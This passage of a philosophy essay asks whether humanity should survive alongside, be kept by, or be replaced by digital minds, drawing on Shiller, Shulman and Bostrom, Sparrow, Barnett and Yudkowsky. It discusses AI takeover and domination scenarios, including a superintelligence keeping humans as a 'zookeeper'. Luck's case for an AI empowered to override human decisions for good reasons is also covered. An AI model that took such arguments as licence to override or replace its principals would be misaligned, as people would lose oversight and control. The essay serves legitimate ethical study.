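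But a long series of respectful changes can destroy a thing. Cohen himself described a man who gradually replaces his defective flesh, including parts of his brain, with perfect artificial substitutes, and called the scene ghastly. Each replacement may be less shocking than a glass tower, so slow change can't be enough to preserve a thing. Something also has to stay the same, but Cohen never says exactly what.

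### What each view implies for the five futures

None of these writers ranked the five futures, but their views imply roughly the following.

| View | Empty | Successor | Emulation | Kept-humans | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenman | Sad for the last generation | Acceptable if the successors care about us and our work | Much the same | Bad if people suffer | Good |
| Cohen | A loss | A loss that a large gain might outweigh | Depends on whether the copies are still what we are | Unjust, so the bias gives way | Good |
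| Scheffler | Ruins many of our projects | Saves some projects, but not the humanity we love | Saves most projects | People survive, but few of their projects do | Good |
| Danaher | Takes meaning from our lives | Good if the successors share our values | Good if the copies do | Poor | Good, and safer than relying on humans alone |
| Frick | A loss | A loss, even if the successors are valuable too | Depends on what counts as humanity | Preserves the species, but may stifle its capacities | Good |

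The table does not specify whether the minds in the successor future share our interests or find them baffling. Danaher would welcome minds that share our interests much more than minds baffled by them, and Lenman probably would too. Cohen and Frick would consider the end of humanity a loss in either case.

Their views also bear on the shared future, where Ruth would keep taking energy from the human towns if digital minds could make better use of it. Cohen would say that the towns are valuable and already exist, so a small gain elsewhere can't justify destroying them. Mogensen notes that Cohen wants us to conserve valuable things that come into existence later as well as those that exist now. The digital minds would therefore get the same protection once they existed, and humans couldn't destroy them just to make room for a slightly better human town. Digital minds that accepted this principle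 would have a reason to spare the towns even if they felt no affection for humans, though a large enough gain in welfare might still outweigh it.

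## Bodies, minds or descent: what a preference for humans attaches to, 2015 to 2023

Tomas wants to conserve humanity, but he hasn't said what humanity is. This is why Cohen's conservatism, the view that we should keep the valuable things we already have, left the emulation future undecided. We can't tell whether copied minds would conserve humanity until we know what we value about humans.

Someone who favours humans might value human bodies and the genome that builds them, or a kind of mind that jokes, sulks and falls in love. They might care about descent, and want the people of the far future to be descended from us, or they might care about a shared history. They might also care about membership itself, as a fan can keep supporting a football club after its players, manager and ground have all changed.

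Your neighbours have human bodies, human minds and human ancestors, so everyday life never makes you choose. Imagined cases can separate the candidates:

- Mei is a human mind copied onto a computer. She is conscious, remembers growing up in Taipei and still argues with her brother.
- Orr is an alien whose planet has never had any contact with Earth. By coincidence he thinks and feels exactly as a human does.
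- A healthy human body has grown to adulthood in a tank without ever being conscious.
- A million years from now, our descendants live in seas of liquid methane, and we could not follow a single one of their thoughts.

In the table, "yes" means that the case contains what such a person favours.

| What someone favours | Mei | Orr | The body in the tank | The far descendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
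| Bodies and genes | No | No | Yes | No |
| A kind of mind | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Descent | Perhaps, if copying counts | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shared history | Yes | No | Hardly | Only if they carry it on |

Membership has no row because it doesn't settle any of the cases. We would first need a rule about who belongs, and that rule would probably mention bodies, minds, descent or history.

If the Earth held ten billion bodies like the one in the tank and nobody else, hardly anyone would say that humanity had survived in a way worth wanting. So bodies can't be enough, though they might still matter in combination with something else. Orr is a harder case. Most of us would give him the same moral status as a human, but if Tomas heard that humanity was about to die out, it would not console him much to know that Orr's planet was doing well. Someone who cared only about the kind of mind should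 be consoled, because plenty of such minds would remain. If you feel as Tomas does, you probably care about descent or history too.

### The argument from no relevant difference

Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, argue that bodies and origins don't matter in themselves. Their argument concerns "human-grade" AI, which would reason much as humans do and have a similar capacity for joy and suffering:

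1. If one being deserves a certain degree of moral consideration and another does not, some relevant difference between them must explain this.
2. There are possible AIs that do not differ from human beings in any such respect.
3. So there are possible AIs that deserve a degree of moral consideration similar to that of human beings.

Denying the first premise would make ethics arbitrary. The second premise depends on what counts as relevant, and Schwitzgebel and Garza propose that only psychological and social properties count. Having a silicon brain could still matter indirectly, for example if silicon could not support consciousness. But the premise is true if even one possible AI is like us in the relevant ways, and they don't think anyone has shown that every possible artificial being must lack consciousness, free will or insight.

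They also argue that a woman would keep all her rights if a small part of her brain were replaced with an artificial part that did exactly the same for her psychology and her relationships. If the replacements continued until nothing natural was left, and no single one took away her rights, the wholly artificial woman would still have them. This assumes that consciousness would survive the replacements, which a sceptic about machine minds will deny.

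The objection most relevant to Tomas concerns distance. Many people think that we owe most to our families, less to neighbours, less again to fellow citizens and less still to distant foreigners. Confucians call this graded love. Perhaps we owe other species, and AIs, even less, or nothing. Schwitzgebel and Garza reply that the extreme version is odious, since it is wrong to torture an intelligent alien just because it isn't one of us. Against the milder version, on which species counts for something, they use a case like Savulescu's silicon neighbours, in which some members of a society discover, along with everyone else, that they have artificial brains. They say that caring less about these people after the discovery would be a cruel mistake and would "wrongly fetishize species membership".

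This is convincing about bodies, because the example changes only what people are made of and where they came from. It shows much less about shared history. The people with artificial brains have been somebody's friends for years, and someone who believes in graded love can say they belong in the inner circles for that reason. Schwitzgebel and Garza can accept this, since they count social relationships as relevant. Orr has no such relationships with us, so a human might owe him less than she owes her friends without thinking he matters less.

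But this version of graded love doesn't reliably favour humans, because some machines may be closer to us than most future humans are. A woman's artificial friend of thirty years is closer to her than any human who will live in the year 100,000. Schwitzgebel and Garza also think that if we create an AI, we would owe it more than we owe a human stranger, because our relationship to it would be roughly that of parents to a child.

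### What has to survive

Mogensen notes that we can't be sure whether to count Neanderthals as human, and that the far future will bring harder cases. He thinks biology won't settle them. How we should define "human survival" depends on why we care about it, so people with different values may reasonably count different beings as human.

A conservative about value will probably want future people to resemble us in body and mind, and will count radically alien descendants as outside humanity. Others care more about which values govern the future, and may not mind if our descendants become very strange, provided they do so for the right reasons. Mogensen suggests that such people could define humanity by the "ratifiability" of the changes that lead from us to later beings, particularly changes in values. A change is ratifiable, roughly, if we could endorse it.

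Suppose people live longer, come to understand each other better, give up cruelty, and after many generations have minds we would barely recognise. On this proposal, they might still be human in the sense that matters, and so might digital minds if the right sort of history led to them. A tyrant's subjects might not be human in that sense if he had bred them to enjoy obedience, even though their bodies were just like ours.

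The proposal seems right that it matters how a change happens, but it is less clear who has to endorse the change. If each generation need only approve of the next, a thousand small changes could lead to something the first generation would have hated. If the first generation must approve of the final result, it may veto real improvements, as people in 1700 would have vetoed some of ours. Mogensen himself thinks our present values are no doubt badly mistaken in various ways. Perhaps we should ask what we would endorse if we understood the whole path and the reasons for each step, though nobody can be very confident of the answer.

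None of this matters much over the next few decades, when the end of *Homo sapiens* would almost certainly be the end of humanity in every other sense. Over a longer period, people could disagree about whether humanity had survived even if they agreed on everything that had happened.

### Price and dignity

*Homo sapiens* survives in the kept-humans future, where people live on because others find them useful or interesting. To see what is wrong with this future, we need to distinguish valuing someone for her useful traits from valuing her for herself.

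An accounting firm values Joan for her skill with figures and lets her go when software does the work more cheaply. Her husband also admires that skill, and they met through it, but he doesn't look for a wife who is better at it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Love* distinguishes caring about someone as a certain type of person, whom another of the same type could replace, from caring about this particular person.

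There is nothing wrong with valuing someone's traits, and most of us want people to value ours, but we care how they do it. *A Temporal Relationship Theory for the Justification of Love* (2025) quotes a passage in which Delaney says that we want to be loved for properties that the lover appreciates in roughly the way we do. A singer would not feel appreciated if her keepers played her songs only because they made the other humans they kept gain weight.

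Kant drew a similar line in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) without relying on love. He said that everything has either a price, which means that something equivalent can replace it, or a dignity, which means that it is above all price and has no equivalent. Skill and hard work, in his account, have a market price because they serve people's needs, while wit and a lively imagination have an "affective price" because they please us even when we need nothing from them.

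In these terms, machines that keep people for their labour, organs or genes put a market price on them, and a superintelligence that keeps us because we are interesting puts an affective price on us. The affective price would protect us only until something more interesting came along. The market price may not last either. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) suggests that slavery would probably be a poor way for a superintelligence to get physical or mental work done. It also lists a "zookeeper" scenario, in which some humans survive and receive some care.

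Kant thought it wrong to treat people merely as means, as if they had no ends of their own. He didn't think it wrong to make use of people, as we do when we hire a plumber. The plumber can refuse the job, and his life doesn't end when the job does.

Kant's distinction gives the captives strong grounds for complaint, but it doesn't support a preference for humans. He based dignity on autonomy, the ability to live by moral laws one gives oneself. As his editors explain, he used "humanity" to mean rational nature, not the human species. So a rational machine would have dignity too, and so would the successors in the successor future.

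Philosophers still disagree about what dignity rests on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Dignity* describes human dignity as a basic worth or status that supposedly belongs to all persons equally. Jordan Walters, in *Love and the Basis of Dignity*, contrasts views that base dignity on capacities such as reason with a political view that bases it on our practice of treating one another as equals. On the political view, the captives have a weaker complaint, because their keepers may never have joined the practice.

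### If only bodies or genes matter

Someone who values only human bodies has no reason to object to the kept-humans future, which contains living human bodies, perhaps billions of them, that good keepers would look after well. They should prefer a farm holding twenty billion people to a shared future with only ten billion, whether or not the people on the farm were awake. Someone who values only the human genome should be satisfied if it were preserved in a well-guarded freezer. Nearly everyone will find these conclusions absurd, which shows that they care about something besides bodies or genomes.

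A preference for descent alone has the same implication, because the captives would be our descendants. So does a preference for membership alone, if being born to human parents is enough to belong.

Someone who values human minds can object if the keepers let those minds go to waste. But keepers who wanted good conversation might encourage wit and learning, which would leave him less to object to. Someone who values self-direction has a firmer objection, because the captives don't decide what their lives are for. So does someone who values relationships. Machines that wanted particular genes would choose who had children with whom, and machines that wanted labour might send a son wherever they needed a worker. Even if the keepers left families together, they could separate them whenever it became convenient.

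The keepers might answer that the captives would never have existed without them and have nothing to resent if their lives are worth living. Schwitzgebel and Garza consider this argument in the case of a robot that costs $10 a month to run, whose owner would rather spend the money on a magazine subscription. They compare him with Ana and Vijay, who have a child, give him eight happy years and then painlessly kill him so they can afford a boat. The couple would never have had him if they had expected to pay for the rest of his childhood, but that doesn't excuse killing him. Creating the child didn't make him theirs to use, and creating the captives wouldn't give machines that right either.

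*The Absurd* (Nagel 1979) gives reasons to doubt that the captives could find meaning in being useful. Nagel imagines learning that other creatures had bred the human race for food. He argues that this wouldn't make our lives meaningful, because we still wouldn't know what made those creatures' lives significant, and even if our role mattered to them, it is not clear why it should matter to us. He contrasts people who serve a cause with chickens raised for food, which have no share in the purpose they serve. People do find fulfilment in serving a cause, but they usually understand it and feel that it is partly theirs.

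### Does comfort change the verdict?

The kept humans in Ruth and Tomas's table live at level 1, barely better than no life at all. Their keepers could probably give them better lives, since *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* estimates that a sufficiently advanced superintelligence could keep humans happy using a negligible share of its resources. If there were 1,000 billion kept humans, all living at level 8, their total welfare would be 8,000 billion, against 5,080 billion in the shared future. Under their rules, which don't depend on who is in charge, Ruth would then rank the farm above the shared future and Tomas would rank it first.

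Ruth could say that people who don't run their own lives can't really be at level 8. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026) offers some evidence for this. It finds that people who leave work by choice may have much better wellbeing than people forced out of it, even when their material circumstances are the same, and concludes that meeting material needs without protecting choice is probably not enough. But these people knew what it was like to choose. People raised in captivity might not miss having a choice, and their keepers could breed them not to miss it.

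In H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine*, the Eloi have become small, weak and childlike by the year 802,701 because earlier people made the world so safe that nobody needed strength or intelligence any more. Perfectionists, who think that human excellence is good in itself, apart from how happy it makes anyone, might object that the Eloi's lives contain none. Their view would explain why Achilles could reasonably choose a short, glorious life over a long, contented one. But Mogensen points out a problem for perfectionists who define excellence as the full development of one's own nature. Once the Eloi have evolved, a simple life fully develops their nature, so on this definition nothing seems to have gone wrong, which he finds hard to believe.

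Kant's view has a similar problem, because people bred to be incapable of autonomy would lack what he thought gave humans their dignity. Modal personism protects those who could have been persons, but it is doubtful that this would still be true of the captives after enough generations of breeding. To explain what is wrong, we have to consider how they came to be this way as well as what they are now. Their ancestors would never have endorsed the change, and on the ratifiability proposal humanity may not have survived on the farm.

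People might also drift into such a life without any breeder. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) describes "happy slaves" who let an AI decide what they eat, whom they date, what job they do and how they vote, because deciding is tiring. Each agrees to every step, but most of us would still be sorry to see humanity end up there. This is another reason to ask whether people would endorse the whole path, not just the next step.

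A kinder case is an AI that looks after people because it cares about them. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, said in 1970 that if we were lucky, computers might keep us as pets. In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Robert Sparrow (2023) argues that even the luckiest pets are not free. He relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's view that one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices without having to answer to the other's interests or opinions, even if it never does interfere. A kind master's slaves still have to stay on his good side. Sparrow also uses Pettit's "eyeball test" of whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. Humans could not do that with a being that was able to destroy them whenever it liked.

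Domination would also be a problem in many versions of the shared future, where neither side owns the other but one may be far more powerful. Rule by Williams's benevolent managers would fail the eyeball test too. Affection alone would not be enough for humans to pass it, but they might pass if several powerful minds kept one another in check, as courts check governments.

Morgan Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that being dominated by the right sort of agent might not be so bad. Luck says that if Sparrow is right, we should also hope there is no God, however good, since God could interfere with us whenever he liked. Luck then imagines that humans grow decadent and decide to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten their luxuries. An AI that can't act against our interests lets them, while an AI that has this power stops them. He thinks the second future is clearly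 better, and concludes that we should want as much freedom as is compatible with someone being able to stop us for good reasons. He compares this to the power parents have over their children, which the children can't control.

Luck is right that freedom from domination can't outweigh everything, and Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which we should agree to become pets. But the aliens are the ones who benefit in the story. The story shows that losing our freedom can be worth it, but it doesn't show that we would lose nothing. Luck also admits that adults differ from children, whom good parents prepare to manage without supervision.

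It therefore matters whether the arrangement can end. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats permanent loss of influence as a loss of humanity's potential, even if people remain numerous and prosperous. It distinguishes how much influence people have at a given time from how likely they are to lose it for good. A patient under anaesthetic has no influence for an hour, and nobody considers this a tragedy. Similarly, people can hand over many decisions as long as they keep some way of changing the goals and rules.

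Tomas could now fix his rule by putting first any future in which humans have a real say in how they live, rather than any future with living humans, and ranking the rest by total welfare. With the original figures, his order from best to worst becomes shared, successor, emulation, kept-humans, empty. Ruth's order now differs only in putting successor above shared.

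## The case for replacing humans with better-off minds, 2017 to 2025

Ruth still prefers the successor future to the shared one because it contains more welfare. Many people will find her choice monstrous, but several writers have defended similar choices.

In *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1988) predicted that within a century machines would become as complex as people and then surpass them. He called the resulting world "postbiological" and denied that being usurped by our "artificial progeny" would mean oblivion. *No Loyalty to DNA*, Leithauser's review of the book, compares the change to a new fork in the tree of life, deeper than the one between plants and animals. The idea still has admirers. *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?* (Spinney, 2026) describes a Silicon Valley dinner whose host told his guests, all of whom worked in AI, that they were the last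 generation that would need to think about having children biologically.

Calling the machines our children makes the forecast sound more welcome, but it gives us no reason to bring it about.

### An argument for stepping aside

*In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (Shiller, 2017) argues for replacing humans with better-off minds, and makes two assumptions. The first is that we will be able to create minds that resemble ours in every morally relevant way we choose, so that they could fall in love, write novels about self-doubt and enjoy mathematics. The second is that it will be fairly easy to leave out our faults, such as aging, cruelty and desires that nothing could satisfy. Evolution gave us traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not they made life pleasant, and a designer need not copy them.

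His main moral premise, the Future Beneficence Principle, is that we should make future generations much better off if the sacrifice for us is comparatively small, even if different beings would then exist.

The last clause deals with a well-known puzzle. Any large policy affects who meets whom, and so which children are born. If we burn coal for another century, the people who suffer from the heat would never have existed under a cleaner policy, so we won't have made them worse off. Most of us still think burning the coal would be wrong. Shiller concludes that it matters how well off future people are, whoever they turn out to be.

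He then argues that we can't limit this concern to avoiding harm. If different people will exist depending on what we do, "don't lower future welfare" can only mean "don't choose the outcome with less welfare", which amounts to "choose the outcome with more". He adds that most policies with large effects on the far future do some good and some harm, so a rule that counted only the harm might forbid nearly all of them.

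The whole argument runs roughly as follows:

1. We will be able to create artificial minds that live much better lives than humans do and use resources more efficiently.
2. Whatever we spend on keeping humanity going, we can't spend on them.
3. Humanity could die out at a comparatively low cost to the people alive at the time.
4. If we can make future generations much better off, and the sacrifice for us is comparatively small, we should do it.
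5. So we should let humanity die out and give its resources to artificial minds.

Shiller calls this conclusion the Artificial Replacement Thesis. He writes that we should "engineer the extinction of the human race", but rules out force and suicide. People might have artificial children instead of biological ones, or each generation might be much smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have their artificial children for company. He claims only that replacing ourselves would be the good and decent thing to do. He leaves open whether it is a duty, and allows that people may have a right to biological children. In a footnote, he says it is about as plausible that we should replace all the other animals too, since many of them lead desperate lives.

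He answers three objections. The first is that struggle and failure may give human lives a depth that perfect lives would lack. He agrees that obstacles can improve a life, but artificial people could have those too. Their designers could make them mortal, bad at gambling or unlucky in love, in whatever mixture was best for them. He argues that it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had already given us the best mixture, and that parents don't teach their children to mismanage money so that they will appreciate being solvent later.

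He thinks it will probably be easier to build artificial minds from scratch than to improve humans, whose bodies nobody designed to be easy to repair. Even perfected humans would need farmland and living space that artificial minds might do without.

Finally, humans might add to the world's diversity, as pandas and blue whales do. Shiller replies that artificial minds could vary far more than humans do, and that humans have destroyed much natural diversity. He also suggests that it may be unfair to create beings who are worse off just to add variety. This last point is odd because a human with a good life would have no complaint about existing. Shiller adds that if we still wanted some humans around, we could keep "a token number" of them in small communities.

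### Where a critic should press

Shiller accepts that some readers will take his conclusion as proof that one of his assumptions is false. He thinks it reasonable to doubt that we could ever know whether we had created artificial minds, but warns that this doubt does not affect the moral question.

A better objection is to the step from which individuals will exist to what kind of being will exist. The coal example shows that we should care about future people whoever they turn out to be, but all of those people are human. The secretary of a chess club may not mind who joins next year, but she would mind if the club closed so that a happier tennis club could use the room. Shiller compares attachment to our own species to biases in favour of our own sex or race, but he considers only a few reasons for the attachment and omits Cohen's, that humanity is valuable and already exists.

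A critic can also dispute how much the last humans would lose. Shiller asks whether they could live in relative comfort, but people who want their songs and towns to outlast them would lose something important even if they were comfortable to the end. He could answer that this loss is small compared with the gains to an enormous number of happy minds. But that requires adding up benefits to minds that don't exist yet, which many of his critics will refuse to do.

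The principle may also be too strong. Perhaps we owe future generations good lives, but not the best lives anyone could have. This would explain why it is wrong to leave them a ruined climate, and it wouldn't require us to make way for someone happier. Improvements above a decent level still seem to matter, since most of us would choose the better of two good futures if we gave up nothing by doing so. But if they matter only a little, they may not justify giving up humanity.

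Keeping a "token number" of humans is an important concession, because it means humans don't go extinct. The dispute is then about how many humans there should be and how much they should have. A small reserve that others maintained for variety would also closely resemble the kept-humans future.

### More welfare from the same resources

Shulman and Bostrom's *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* examines in detail how much more efficient artificial minds might be, which Shiller says little about. They call a being a super-beneficiary if it is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being, and they describe nine ways digital minds might qualify.

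Some of these ways depend on how little energy digital minds need and how fast they run. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, the same energy would support 120 times as much life. A digital mind on fast hardware might live through thousands of years in one calendar year. Other ways depend on what well-being is. If it is pleasure, engineers could remove the boredom that makes human pleasures fade. If it is getting what you want, they could create a mind whose only desire was that at least fourteen stars exist. Not everyone would call that a good life, but Shulman and Bostrom argue only that at least one of these ways will probably work.

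In *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, David Mathers points out that the paper he is discussing seems to conflate two claims, that a single digital mind might get more out of a resource than a human would and that a great many digital minds might get more in total. The difference matters in an emergency. If a billion digital minds each have lives about as good as ours, their combined interests are enormous, but none of them has a better claim than a human to the last place in a lifeboat.

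Shulman and Bostrom also argue that super-beneficiaries would create problems for people who aren't utilitarians. Suppose a government pays everyone a basic income, and digital minds can copy themselves in minutes. If every copy qualifies, the money soon runs out. If the government instead gives money to whoever would benefit most, it may have to choose between a day of life for a human and a year for a digital mind. Equal votes would give the digital minds control of the government. Humans could limit copying, and Shulman and Bostrom think this might be fair, because we would probably limit human reproduction too if people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine.

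We could avoid these problems by not creating super-beneficiaries. Nicholas Agar argued in 2010 that humans have a reason to oppose creating beings whose claims would outweigh ours. Refusing to create them is easier to defend than refusing to help them once they exist, especially for people who think morality is about improving people's lives and doesn't require us to create new happy people. But if we have duties only to people who already exist, we have no moral reason to protect later generations from climate change, which most people find hard to accept.

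Shulman and Bostrom prefer a compromise. If super-beneficiaries got 99.99 percent of all resources and humans got 0.01 percent, a utilitarian would have nearly everything she wanted. Humans might be at least 90 percent as satisfied as if they had everything, because Shulman and Bostrom expect total wealth to be many orders of magnitude greater than today's. The agreement would be hard to keep once humans were a tiny minority. We might design digital minds to support it, much as many people now support spending money on white rhinos and the British Royal Family. But we would be shaping minds to accept an arrangement that suits us, and we would object if machines bred humans to accept one that suited machines.

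### Ten billion humans or a hundred billion others

Suppose a planet's resources could support either 10 billion humans at welfare 50 or 100 billion other minds at welfare 80. If humans got a tenth of the resources and the other minds got the rest, there would be 1 billion humans and 90 billion other minds. The table compares these three worlds under three views about how to value a population. Welfare is on the same invented scale as before, and all the figures except the averages are in billions.

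| View | Humans only | Other minds only | Humans get a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 500 | 8,000 | 7,250 |
| Average welfare | 50 | 80 | 79.7 |
| Critical level of 60 | −100 | 2,000 | 1,790 |

On the critical-level view, the value a life adds to the world is its welfare minus some critical level, which here is 60. Each human has a welfare of 50, so 10 billion of them make the world worse than an empty one, even though all their lives are worth living. People usually adopt a critical level to avoid preferring huge populations of barely tolerable lives, but if they set it too high, they must also prefer an empty planet to one full of fairly happy humans.

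All three views favour the other minds, but for different reasons. On the average view, population size doesn't matter, so a single mind at 81 would be better than either world. On the total view, the other minds' world is 16 times as good as the human one, mostly because it has ten times as many lives, each only 1.6 times as good as a human life.

On the total view, giving humans a tenth of the resources reduces welfare by only about 9 percent, from 8,000 billion to 7,250 billion. Ruth would still refuse if she cared only about total welfare. But someone who thinks there is even a modest chance that humanity matters for its own sake might find that loss acceptable.

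### How to count humans for more

Tomas could try to protect humans by giving their welfare extra weight. On the total view, that weight would have to be above 16 for the human world to be better. If he used the same weight for people who already exist, he would have to treat one human's headache as worse than sixteen equally painful headaches in other minds, which is just what Singer objected to.

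Weighting human welfare more heavily also fails to give Tomas the future he wants, because no weight makes the shared world better than both of the others. In this example, each extra unit of resources a group receives adds as much welfare as the one before. So every unit should go to the other minds at a weight of 15, and to humans at a weight of 17.

Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, offers a more principled way to weight welfare. He thinks public officials should serve their own community. The mayor of Chicago shouldn't sell the city's parks to pay for a computer that feels superhuman bliss, however much bliss it would feel. He proposes multiplying each being's well-being, w, by its connectedness, c, to the pattern of history, relationships and projects that makes up the community, and then adding up the results:

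Value = Σ c × w

In the example, humans would win if the other minds were on average less than a sixteenth as connected to the community as humans. Hendrycks also divides the credit for shared information among everyone who carries it. If ten minds carry the same memory, each gets a tenth of the credit, so a thousand copies would add no more than ten equally happy copies. This stops anyone from outvoting humanity by making trillions of nearly identical minds.

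But the same rule applies to people. A refugee who arrived last week shares little of the community's history, so her pain would probably count for less than a lifelong resident's. Hendrycks says that weak connections still count for something, but that may not be an adequate answer. His weights also don't favour humans simply for being human. He expects digital minds to become part of our communities, and if they were varied and well connected enough, their interests could together outweigh ours.

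Tomas could instead add a fixed bonus if humanity survived, however many humans there were. A bonus of more than 750 billion would make the shared world better than the one without humans. But keeping only a million humans would earn the same bonus and reduce total welfare by just 0.75 billion, because they would need only 0.01 percent of the resources, the share in Shulman and Bostrom's compromise. So the bonus favours the smallest population that still counts as humanity, which again leads to Shiller's token communities.

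Tomas might instead require enough humans, and then judge futures by total welfare. If a billion were enough, he would choose the shared world. This seems closest to what he wants, since he has never asked for as many humans as possible. He would have to explain why a billion is enough, perhaps by saying that a billion people could keep thousands of languages alive and survive a plague. No exact number will be convincing. He would also have to limit what he would do to reach that number, or he might make every other mind miserable to raise the human population from 999 million to a billion. His current rule puts first any future where humans have a real say in their lives. It doesn't require any particular number of humans, so a single self-governing village would satisfy it.

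A constraint against killing works differently, because it doesn't make any of these worlds better or worse. It forbids murdering 10 billion humans to make room for happier minds, and equally forbids deleting happy digital minds to make room for humans. It doesn't forbid having fewer children, so anyone who objects to replacement only because it would involve killing has no objection to Shiller's proposal.

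### Going extinct and being extinct

In 2025 Émile Torres classified views about human extinction using the distinction between going extinct and being extinct. On equivalence views, extinction is bad only if the process involves suffering or cuts lives short, so it need not be bad if everyone freely stopped having children. On further-loss views, the absence of humans afterwards is also bad, perhaps because future happiness would be lost or humanity's work would be left unfinished. Pro-extinctionists think the world would be better without humans, though most condemn killing people to bring that about.

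If one disaster killed 99 percent of humanity and another killed everyone, an equivalence theorist would think the second was worse because of the extra deaths and suffering. Derek Parfit, who held a further-loss view, thought the difference between these two disasters was far greater than the difference between peace and the first, because only the second would end human history.

The classification helps separate objections to replacement, but we also need to ask what comes after us. Ruth would consider an empty planet a terrible loss, yet she thinks happy successors would more than make up for our extinction. Tomas thinks something would be lost even then. Shiller is a pro-extinctionist only in the sense that he wants better-off minds to take our place, so his argument doesn't support an empty Earth. Equivalence theorists can't help him much, because even if a peaceful extinction wouldn't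 be bad, it doesn't follow that we have any reason to arrange one.

Torres also warns that people mean different things by "humanity". Bostrom once defined it as intelligent life that originated on Earth. On that definition, an AI that killed all of us might count as humanity, in which case humanity wouldn't have gone extinct.

Vilaça (2026), in *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, complains that Torres doesn't explain why these are the three main views and relies on too few sources for claims about whole schools of thought. He also objects that Torres linked a paper Vilaça wrote with Andrea Lavazza to "digital eugenics". That paper argues that if extinction were imminent and unavoidable, creating silicon successors that preserved some of what is valuable about humans would be better than doing nothing. Vilaça is right that this doesn't amount to favouring extinction,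 since people can plan for an outcome without wanting it.

### Does the case for delaying AI depend on a preference for humans?

Some people want to slow down AI development to protect the far future. They argue that extinction would destroy nearly all the value of the future, whereas a delay would only postpone it a little, so even a small reduction in the risk of extinction would be worth a long delay.

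In 2025 Matthew Barnett objected that this reasoning applies better to an asteroid than to an AI. An asteroid might leave no civilisation, but AIs that killed or overpowered us might go on to build their own. A utilitarian should count the deaths of everyone alive as a horrific loss, but she shouldn't assume that the rest of the future would be worthless. Barnett concluded that the usual case for delay implicitly relies on a preference for the human species. He had made a related argument in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), which considers three moral perspectives. Delay seemed clearly beneficial to him from only one of them, which he didn't find compelling.

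Barnett cares more about people alive now, and thinks that many of them could die if delay holds up medical progress. In reply to a reader, he imagined a ten-year pause that reduced the risk of an AI catastrophe from 2 percent to 1 percent. If AI could otherwise have prevented every death in those years, about 68 million a year, 680 million people would die because of the pause, or roughly 8 percent of the people now alive. But it is very generous to assume that AI would prevent every death from the first day. The comparison also leaves out anyone born later, and the case for delay was mostly about them.

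Some readers accepted the charge and were happy to say that they valued human civilisation. JKM (2026) received a similar answer to a related complaint about effective altruists, who aim to do as much good as they can. In *Longtermist EA's Hidden Human Bias*, JKM argued that people who claim to be impartial shouldn't assume that humans must survive and stay in charge, since humans might spread factory farming to other planets. One reader, Nick Laing, replied that he was very happy with a bias towards humans, and suggested having two schools of thought, one that served human interests and one that tried to be completely impartial. JKM was disappointed, but Laing was at least honest about the premise he relied on.

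Other critics of Barnett replied that a utilitarian can have good reasons for delay. If a civilisation of AIs might turn out wonderful or dreadful, a few years spent improving the odds could be worth a great deal, whatever the AIs are made of. Barnett granted that such an argument was possible, but said hardly anyone had given evidence for it. If we know nothing about what AIs will value, he thought, we have no more reason to delay than to hurry. This overlooks that if we wait, we can still create successors later, but once they are in control, we may not be able to change our minds. However, waiting is valuable only if we learn something in the meantime, and people will die while we wait.

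People also disagree about what makes a future good. Someone who replied to *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* cared more about which kinds of beings would exist than how many, and wanted the future to reflect the preferences that people would endorse after careful thought. Other humans might reach similar conclusions if they thought carefully, and an AI might not. Barnett pointed out that AIs learn from human writing, so their values might not be so foreign. He also suggested that people who talk about protecting "human values" substitute "North American values" and see whether their sentences still sound reasonable.

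Barnett is right that we can't compare an AI takeover to an asteroid strike without considering what the AIs would be like. But his comparison to an ordinary change of generations also depends on what they would be like. We already know that our grandchildren will feel pain when they take over, and we can be fairly sure that some of them will be funny.

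## Whether non-human successors would have anything worth valuing, 2018 to 2025

Shiller assumed that humanity's successors would live well. Some people who give humans no special weight still oppose replacement because they expect this assumption to be false. They think most minds that could replace us would never do anything worth doing. Ruth could agree with them without changing her principles, since she ranks the successor future first only because its minds are flourishing.

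### One missing value

The best-known statement of this view is Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009). He doesn't object to a galaxy full of strange beings whose pleasures he could never understand, and says the future will look like that if things go right. But he thinks the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by something that has inherited human morals, and the standards we use to improve them, reliably and in detail.

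He supports this by removing one human value at a time:

- A mind without boredom might find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time.
- A mind that wanted the right feelings, but didn't care what they were about, might feel that it had helped a friend or made a discovery without doing either.
- A mind that valued everything we do except experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky wasn't sure that this one was possible.

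Each of these minds has nearly all of our values, yet he thinks the future it made would be worth almost nothing. He claims that more than one omission would be this bad, but not that every omission would.

A superintelligence that didn't value novelty would not be making a mistake by its own standards, so it would have no mistake to notice. Someone who wanted only the best possible dinner each night would try every restaurant in town, then order the best dish forever. Almost any mind has a use for exploring until it finds the best option. Wanting novelty for its own sake is a quirk of human evolution, and Yudkowsky sees no reason to expect it in other minds. His standard example of a mind without such quirks is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that wants only as many paperclips as possible.

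The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Valuable things exist in any quantity only if something that values them works to produce them.
2. Most possible minds lack at least one of the crucial values.
3. A very powerful mind will pursue its own goals to extremes, and will see no reason to adopt a value it lacks.
4. Extreme pursuit of a goal that differs even slightly from ours can leave almost nothing we would value.
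5. So if we hand the future to a mind without taking great care over its values, the future will probably be worth almost nothing.

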